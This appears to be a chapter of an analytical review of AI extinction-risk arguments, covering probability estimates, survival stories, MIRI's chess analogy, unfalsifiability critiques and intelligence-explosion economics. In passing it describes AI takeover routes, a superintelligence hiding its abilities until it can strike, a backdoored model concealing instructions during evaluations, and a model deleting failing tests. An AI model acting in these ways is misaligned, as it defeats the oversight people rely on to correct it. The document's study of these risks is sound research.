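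He worries that people who ask about catastrophe picture one AI system and consider whether it would take over. Safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that would take over. A reader who pictures a single system may therefore find it hard to give the premises the very high probabilities Lifland thinks could be justified.

Carlsmith thought the question was too broad, since a good future also depends on avoiding misuse, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the report could put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland answered that we can ask which states are stable without asking which are ideal.

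Over an unlimited period, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because a humanity that never becomes safe will probably suffer a catastrophe eventually. With a deadline, the answers can differ much more. Someone might think, for instance, that by 2070 there is a 40% chance of lasting safety, a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a 45% chance that neither has happened yet. For that person, the chance of not reaching safety by 2070 is 60%, but the chance of catastrophe is still only 15%. Lifland predicted that his 30% estimate for Carlsmith's six premises would rise to 35–40% if it covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

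### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the usual question by asking how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and they divide the answers into four kinds.

In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues object that AI can help to improve AI, and that even human-level systems could be dangerous if millions of them ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. Some sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles are more relevant to the next few decades than to millennia. Today's AI agents have already made the objection about planning much weaker.

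In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every company and government could gain by breaking it. A serious accident might persuade everyone to support a ban, but air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, and humanity has banned neither cars nor the sources of air pollution. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that safety work that prevents a small accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed.

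The third story is *alignment*, in which powerful AI systems don't want to destroy us. Indifference would be enough. But companies want AI workers that advance their interests against other people's, and AI systems would compete with humans for resources and control. If an AI left us alone, its developers would try to build one they could use instead.

The last story is *oversight*, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every check depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an 86% chance of disaster over 2,000 years. To keep the total below 5%, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 39,000. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new dangers outpace them.

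They then work out the risk for several imaginary people. Each person gives every story a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
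| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

"Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic and very long-lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The pessimist's total is 6,561 times the strong optimist's because four ninefold differences in the chance of failure are multiplied together.

The moderate optimist's 6% is Soares's 1/2ⁿ with four steps. Cappelen and colleagues therefore use the form of argument that Soares says makes catastrophe look unlikely, yet they still conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to stay below 5%. They consider that a strong commitment, but it is less extreme than it sounds, because a 50% chance that alignment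 works and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails already add up to 75%.

### What the survival stories leave out

Cappelen and colleagues choose not to discuss how AI would destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that their case against the alignment story needs such a mechanism. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but those facts alone don't show that they will destroy humanity. To argue that they will, one would have to bring in things like nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

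Svarc makes a similar point about power. Power is useful for many goals, but a father who needs some power to look after his children doesn't always want more of it. The argument needs the stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc also finds the evidence about training weak. One study that Cappelen and colleagues cite includes a language model that learned to ask a needless question before working out a sum, which is very different from wanting to destroy anyone.

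Cappelen and colleagues replied that humans may be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves, and that over thousands of years nation-states do pose a serious risk of extinction. The first reply explains why restraints that work on states might fail on AI, but not why an AI would want to go so far. The second makes the conclusion depend on a very long period, so it is little help in judging the risk this century.

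Leonard Dung worries about missing survival stories. For example, many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control, might each stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight, but people who estimate the chance of oversight may never think of it. Dung argues that adding a story called "anything else" wouldn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't considered. The students who saw the shortened fault tree had this difficulty.

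Dung proposes using both kinds of list. Each leaves out some possibilities, so a list of ways to survive tends to overestimate the risk and gives an upper bound, while a list of ways to die tends to underestimate it and gives a lower bound. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's original 5% and the alignment fan's answers would place the risk between 5% and 22%, if we ignore small differences in what counts as catastrophe. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's answers would have a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 0.01%, and would have to change at least one of them. This is a useful check, but both bounds assume that the probabilities on the lists are right. If people overrate the probability of a vivid story, the lower bound can end up above the true risk.

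Another weakness of the upper bound is that it leaves out gradual harm. Kate Vredenburgh points out that AI could make politics, the economy and the armed forces more fragile as it spreads through them. A shock could then bring them down together, as in a financial crisis that no single bank intended. The AI systems involved needn't be extremely powerful, so a technical plateau might not prevent this. Suppose 4% of the futures with a technical plateau end in such a collapse. The moderate optimist gives the plateau a 50% chance, so this adds two percentage points and raises the total from about 6% to 8%.

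### Routes to extinction and the checkpoints along them

Svarc's demand for a mechanism is a common one. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear about extinction from AI and ask "But how?". They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tell one story for each:

- *Nobody*: robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. They find solar panels more profitable than farms, and people starve.
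- *States*: drone fleets follow automatic rules for retaliation, and border clashes escalate into a world war.
- *Institutions*: robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a disease after making a vaccine for its staff.
- *Individuals*: terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world and then carry it out.
- *AI*: two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material.

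The five categories cover every possible case in which AI leads to the killing of all or nearly all humans, but this follows from logic and is not evidence that any of them will happen. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. The stories are how-possibly models of uneven quality. In one story, for instance, terrorists practise until "they work out all the potential issues", which leaves out the steps a sceptic would ask about. Humans intend to kill in three of the five stories, so those three fall outside the argument about misaligned AI.

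The strongest challenge to such lists is that the routes may share points at which humans could intervene. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, then describe several of these points. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could do all of this. Governments would have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, and people would have to approve more power stations and data centres, which "do not build themselves". An AI might manipulate people into helping it, but Richards and colleagues think training and software could make this harder, as they do with email fraud.

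A checkpoint protects us only if people notice the danger and act on it. Companies are already building data centres as fast as they can for ordinary commercial reasons, so this checkpoint is unlikely to stop anything unless people see the construction itself as a warning. An AI that still needs human workers could also take control first and keep the workers. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, the AI systems keep the survivors comfortable while they secretly build a robot economy, and by then nobody has the power to investigate. The need for human labour delays extinction in that story, but it doesn't prevent the loss of control.

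Even so, Richards and colleagues' point matters to anyone who adds up routes, because four of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, all except the one about terrorists, rely on robots that can do a great deal of physical work. If such robots take much longer to arrive than expected, all four routes become less likely together.

### Ten routes with one thing in common

Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

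1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Now suppose that all ten require the same precondition, such as capable robots, and that this has a 20% chance of being met. Each route can still have a 10% chance overall, if it has a 50% chance once the precondition is met. The chance of at least one is then

0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.20

or 20%, and no number of extra routes with the same precondition could raise it further. The ten individual probabilities are identical in the two cases.

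Small errors in the estimate for each route also add up as the list gets longer. If each of ten independent routes has a true chance of 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 18%. Someone who puts each at 5% will get 40%, though 5% still seems low. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and it may be harder to catch because people rarely calculate the total. They often describe the case for catastrophe as disjunctive and let listeners assume it must be likely.

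A tree of possibilities makes double counting easier to avoid. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* describes one built at AI Safety Camp 2026, in a project led by Sean Herrington. The branches at each level are mutually exclusive, and each has a probability of happening and a probability of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these two probabilities for each branch and adding the results gives the total probability of catastrophe, as in the law of total probability. The tool also calculates how sensitive the total is to each estimate. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a single AI comes to dominate the world, then raising the chance of catastrophe in that branch by 10 percentage points raises the total by three percentage points. A precondition shared by several routes can have its own branch near the top of the tree, so that people enter its probability only once.

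### One AI project and all of them

A contributor to the forum LessWrong has suggested that both sides are right about different things. Catastrophe from any one project to build highly capable AI is conjunctive. The AI must have goals that give it a reason to take over if it is misaligned (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must gain access to outside resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). For the first such project, these figures multiply to about 5%. But humanity has to survive every project, so the total risk is disjunctive, and the contributor puts it at about 25%.

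This is close to Lifland's worry about people who picture a single system. It also shows how much the total risk depends on the later projects. If each carried the same independent risk as the first, five or six projects would be enough for the total to reach 25%, and twenty would bring it to 66%. The contributor expects the outcomes to be highly correlated, and expects developers to get better at alignment through practice and with help from aligned AI. If the risk halved with each new project, the total would never rise above about 10%, however many projects there were. The same arithmetic applies to Cappelen and colleagues' argument about oversight. If the risks shrink fast enough, they won't accumulate towards certainty, even over thousands of years.

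Later projects could also be more dangerous than the first, because as the technology spreads, less careful groups may build systems that only the leading laboratories could build before. The contributor therefore thinks it is crucial to limit how many groups can build such systems and to find alignment methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable.

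## Predicting that a superintelligence would win without saying how

Yudkowsky and MIRI have described some routes to catastrophe, but they argue that their case doesn't need one. In their view, we can predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity without knowing what it would do, just as we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner.

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player if you can't predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart, so he would guess that either player's next move is whatever looks best to him. His belief about Kasparov still has content, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win.

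MIRI's *The Problem* extends this to the whole world. It quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook and who compares the world to a larger chess board on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. The argument has four lines:

1. A much stronger chess player will beat you, although you can't say which moves it will make.
2. Real conflicts work the same way: the side that is much better at the relevant skills wins.
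3. A superintelligence would be much better than humanity at every relevant skill.
4. So if a superintelligence tried to defeat humanity, it would win.

Most of the difficulty is in line 2, which people who use the analogy often leave unstated. Line 4 begins with "if" because skill alone doesn't decide what happens. As one reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out, we can predict Kasparov's victory only because we know that he is trying to win. MIRI accordingly gives separate arguments that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to remove us and that it would be able to. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence must never try to kill us, "because it would succeed". A review in Lawfare counts this among three questions that the book leaves open.

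MIRI accepts that nobody can predict the specifics, but warns against concluding from this that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. That would be like giving yourself a 50% chance in a lottery because you will either win or lose. The warning is fair, but not knowing the specifics doesn't make bad outcomes likely either. MIRI still needs the four lines, or something like them, to show that most of the possible outcomes are bad.

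### Why the prediction works in chess

Chess players have ratings, which go up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 200 points gives 76%, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. Stockfish 14, a version of one of the strongest chess programs, has an estimated rating of 3549. An amateur rated 1100 is 2,449 points behind, and the formula gives them about a 1 in 1.3 million chance.

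Nobody has played the millions of games it would take to check that figure, and the formula is crude for such large gaps. But a chain of results connects the two players, since amateurs play club players, club players play masters, masters play grandmasters, and grandmasters have played programs. We can be confident that the amateur will lose an ordinary game, whether the true chance of winning is one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

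Chess ratings also show that small improvements in skill can add up to near-certain victory. In Yudkowsky's fable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player called Mr Humman underestimates this effect. He reasons that the most important lessons come first, so someone who has played three times as many games might be only 10% better at using a knight to attack two pieces at once. The effect of small improvements is harder to judge outside chess. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* publishes an email exchange that grew out of his article on diminishing returns to intelligence, and neither side of that debate has comparable ratings to consult.

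The stronger player doesn't have to be perfect. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that humans can solve because every move is forced, while programs fail because there are too many possibilities to search. Stockfish still beats every human player. So finding something that humans do better than a superintelligence wouldn't show that humans would win.

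But chess is an unusually controlled contest. The rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and nobody can unplug the opponent or bring in a third player. The two sides also start with equal forces.

### Taking pieces away from the stronger player

An amateur rated about 1100 tested how much those equal forces matter by playing full-strength Stockfish after removing some of its pieces before the game. By the usual scoring, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five and a bishop three, and each side normally starts with 39 points.

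| Stockfish played without | Amateur's lead in material | Amateur's results | What the handicap was worth in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | Won 9 games out of 10 | About 2,800 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won about half | About 2,450 |
| A rook | 15% | One win and one draw in about 50 games | About 1,800 |

The last column shows how far the amateur's rating would have to rise to produce the same results in ordinary games. The samples are small, so these figures are rough, but the head start turned a player with about a one-in-a-million chance into a heavy favourite. Even in chess, then, a much stronger player won't necessarily win if the weaker side starts far enough ahead. In the extreme case, a player with only a king can't win, however skilled, because a king can't give checkmate alone.

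The point values of chess pieces are a poor guide to how much a handicap matters. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but taking them away from Stockfish made far more difference than taking away a rook. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of its opponent's lead.

The weaker side also has to know how to use its advantage. The amateur avoided blunders and traded pieces whenever possible, which simplified the game and made the remaining lead proportionally larger. A strong player who has given many students an extra knight estimates that the knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

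Against a much stronger chess player, extra minds may help much less than extra pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from scratch in less than 24 hours. The author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. If conflict with a superintelligence is similar, having eight billion people to think would help humanity less than owning the world's factories, power stations and weapons.

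### A rating for general ability

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". A definition like that is good enough for chess, because chess skill is whatever wins chess games, and we want to predict who will win the next one. The argument about superintelligence is weaker because it relies on ability at some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, to predict the result of a very different contest.

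Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". The first of the letter's four arguments is that believers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing AI. Pinker holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it needs knowledge of the world "attainable only by observation and experimentation".

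On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case requires nothing so mysterious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He adds that abilities tend to go together. Rats that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and researchers have found similar patterns across primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

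Alexander also points to Pinker's record on AI. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, when Pinker and Alexander discussed language models in 2022, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids.

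Alexander has been right, and Pinker wrong, about whether AI would keep improving. The correlations also give some reason to expect that a system that is very good at mathematics and programming will be good at other things. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Alexander's evidence is strong on direction, but line 3 requires more than a ranking. To predict the winner of a conflict, we would also need to know how large the gap is in the skills that decide conflicts.

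Pinker published a much longer reply in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, reports that Pinker dismissed numerical estimates of the risk as "moods with decimal points". The phrase is unfair to forecasters who track their accuracy, but it captures a difference from chess, where predicting thousands of results justifies a rating's precision.

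### Knowledge that takes experiments

Pinker's point about experiments holds even if intelligence is a quantity. A very clever system might still have to wait for cells to grow or metal to cool. MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concludes that they would beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

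MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times as fast doesn't mean developing technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that is 100 times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping 100 times faster. A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thought and one year of tests. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking would take about eight hours, but the tests would still take a year. The project would be finished about ten times as fast, and thinking even faster would barely shorten it further.

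The only way to go much faster is to need less testing. MIRI compares software developers at Google, who test several designs a day, with the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. A fast mind could work like the probe designers on every project. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than anything on a human scale. If methods like these removed three-quarters of the testing, the project would take three months.

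Whether they could remove that much depends on how well existing knowledge supports simulation. Engineers can simulate a space probe because they know the laws that govern its flight. Nobody has equally reliable equations for how a new microbe would behave in a human body or how a government would respond to a threat. Recent progress in AI is weak evidence on this question, because it has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work without waiting for results from the outside world.

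### Humanity's extra pieces

Humanity would start a conflict with large material advantages. The AI would still depend on human workers, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, and if people discovered it early it would also face the world's armed forces. Suppose that a superintelligence is 2,400 points ahead of humanity on an imaginary scale of skill at conflict, and that humanity's advantages are worth some number of points on the same scale:

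| Value of humanity's advantages | Chance that the superintelligence wins |
|---|---|
| 1,600 points | 99% |
| 2,400 points | 50% |
| 3,200 points | 1% |

Someone who is certain that the gap in skill is enormous, but thinks the three values equally likely, should still put the chance at 50%. So if we use the chess analogy, we don't have to say how the superintelligence would win, but we do have to say how large a handicap it could overcome.

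MIRI's best reply is that the handicap needn't last. A superintelligence would hide its abilities and avoid a fair fight, making itself undetectable or indispensable until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many attempts at once. In chess terms, the stronger player can put off the game until it has its pieces back. This reply is serious because companies and governments already give AI systems money, computers and access to other people's systems for ordinary commercial reasons. But it still depends on part of the missing mechanism, because the AI has to gain resources without alarming anyone while it is weak enough to lose.

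MIRI also argues that skill should count for more in real life than in chess, because there are far more possible moves. Noughts and crosses supports this, since it has so few moves that any careful adult can get a draw, however clever the opponent. But extra possibilities favour the cleverer side when thinking harder can reveal which option will work, and sometimes it can't. If two people have to predict the weather on a particular day next year, a meteorologist will hardly do better than anyone else, because tiny disturbances grow until they make the forecast useless.

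Other AI systems could also help humanity against a superintelligence. One blogger described a ten-step takeover plan that used only familiar methods, such as earning money and hiring people, and asked Twitter users about each step. They most doubted the step of stopping other superintelligences from existing, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably work. A poll of one blogger's followers doesn't measure the real odds, but the blogger agreed that the plan depends mostly on this step. The chess analogy leaves it out because chess has only two players.

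### Gowers's layers of argument

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes several layers of argument. The bottom layer consists of the objections that come to mind first, the next of the usual answers to them, the next of replies to those answers, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument that has a well-known answer, and he says that his own arguments against extinction risk were of that kind until recently.

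In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. MIRI answers that "goal-oriented" behaviour doesn't require feelings or human-like desires, only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular outcome. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, always plays to win, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another.

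*Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post, objects that developers train every AI in a more or less narrow setting, and that no training environment is as complex as the real world. Persistence on a chess board might therefore be little evidence of persistence anywhere else. A commenter replied that MIRI claims only that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the world as Stockfish is in chess, not that Stockfish will become a superintelligence.

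That reply makes the claim clearer but gives no new reason to believe it. MIRI's reason is that long tasks run into unexpected problems, so a system can complete them only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles. AI agents that work for a day on a programming task behave somewhat like this. It doesn't follow that they will resist when the obstacle is a person who wants to switch them off.

*Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists more first-layer questions that the book takes up, such as how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. The second is close to Pinker's point about experiments, which MIRI's answer doesn't fully resolve. A first-layer objection can be right even if it has a standard answer, because the answer may be bad. Gowers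 is too uncertain to recommend a position, but he asks people who dismiss the risk to learn the standard answers and respond to them. People who rely on the chess analogy should likewise have a response to the objection based on games with a missing queen.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a sharper version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and its critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and they say the book doesn't contain one. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

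Millions of people use AI every day, and Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that we rarely, if ever, catch these systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the systems to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that anybody's friendly behaviour could be doubted in a similar way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't believe that without specific evidence.

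Suppose a dangerous AI would act friendly 90% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that an AI is dangerous, and then sees it act friendly, should lower that probability only to 48%. Someone who starts at one in a million should stay very close to one in a million. We trust the colleague because we already know a great deal about colleagues. Since the friendly act changes either estimate so little, Barnett et al. need a separate reason to start low with AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares need one to start high.

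Both sides offer an analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which produced humans who want many things besides passing on their genes. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can act only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. One commenter replied that developers have much less control than the comparison suggests, because they adjust the connections through a simple scoring rule and a simple update rule, which would easily fit into DNA. Another pointed out that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent human could be dangerous.

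Most of this concerns what an AI would want. On whether it would win, Barnett and colleagues object to the book's sharp division between a time when AI is too weak to kill us and a later time when its makers get no second chance. They see a continuum between the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world. They think AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

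Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy about a dragon, which participants in the online discussion of *The Problem* extended. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will eventually be able to burn it down. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, its keepers need methods that work on the adult, but they have practised only on the young. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between the test and the real thing matters only if it makes the method fail.

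A defender of the dragon argument then imagined two dozen such differences between weak and powerful AI. Researchers notice early signs of half of them and foresee half of the rest, which leaves six. If each of the six independently has a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is 47%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 6%. We can't infer which figure is closer from the existence of a gap between before and after. The critic's strongest reason for worry is that an AI might deliberately behave well until it could take over, because then the absence of visible problems would be closely tied to the danger.

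Another objection in the same discussion is that MIRI's argument has "missing steps". If systems about as capable as humans exist for several years before far more capable ones do, a lot of capable AI will be available to help with safety work and defence when the contest begins. One participant thought a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely. A defender of MIRI's position doubted that anyone could predict much about that period. If so, that is a reason for less confidence in both directions, including in the estimate in *The Problem* that the chance of extinction is upwards of 90% without an aggressive policy response.

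### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat us, but researchers can test the lines that lead to that conclusion. Contests with handicaps would test line 2 most directly. For example, researchers could set successive generations of AI attackers against weaker defenders who control the network and own more machines, and record how large an advantage the defenders need to win half the time. The chess analogy would gain support if that advantage kept growing with each generation, and if the same happened in business competition and military simulations. It would lose support if the advantage levelled off, or if success in one kind of contest poorly predicted success in another.

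We can assess Pinker's point by watching how much AI shortens projects that depend on physical tests. If a new machine went from idea to reliable use in weeks, after only a few trials, that would suggest that simulation can replace much of the physical experimenting. Medicines are less useful evidence because regulators require long trials that a hostile AI could ignore.

MIRI has also made predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, which partly answers the charge that its argument is unfalsifiable. It expects AI to look more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks, and deception to become a more serious problem as AI becomes more capable. It cites Anthropic's January 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which an AI concealed its secret instructions during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. If several generations of much more capable agents pursued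 long tasks and still readily accepted correction, that would count against MIRI's account, provided that the tests could detect a system that was only pretending to accept it.

Developers could test how well safety methods carry over by applying the methods that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and counting the new kinds of failure. The critic of the dragon argument expected methods that had held up through many rounds of testing to keep working after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. An opponent replied that current methods were already failing, since one of Anthropic's models was deleting the tests its code didn't pass instead of fixing the code. Each side could predict the count in advance, which would answer Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the theory explains events only afterwards.

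An AI that is waiting for its chance would pass ordinary tests of this kind. Researchers could study this problem by training a hidden aim into a model and asking less capable auditors to find it. If the auditors kept succeeding as the gap in capability grew, there would be less reason to think that a superintelligence could stay hidden until it was ready. If they began to fail while the gap was still small, MIRI's picture of an opponent that chooses when the conflict begins would look much more likely.

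## From automated AI research to superintelligence: turning a missing step into a measurable one

Many arguments for a fast takeoff include the step that superintelligence will soon follow once AI automates AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good took this step in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes at length. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

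That doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better still, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds, because ideas may get harder to find, or the loop may have to wait for something that AI can't speed up. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Grace made a similar complaint about feedback loops. The missing step is a quantity that economists have tried to measure.

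### Replacing "soon after" with a number

They use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Economists usually expect less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

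While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r exceeds 1.

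If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference, λ − β. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace:

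| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | About 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 2½ years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | About 17 months |

The two middle rows have the same r, but one takes twice as long as the other. So knowing that r is 1.2 isn't enough to work out how long "soon after" means.

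### What researchers have estimated

The last row of the table comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which averages estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end of the 17 months.

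Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. But the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which the loop dies out.

The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although they are supposed to get in one another's way. This may be because computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so the calculation attributes to researchers some gains that came from having more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates of r too high. For example, if half of the measured λ came from extra chips, λ would be 0.70 and r would be about 0.7.

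Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could match Radford, running more copies of the same AI helps less than the estimates assume, and making each copy more capable helps more.

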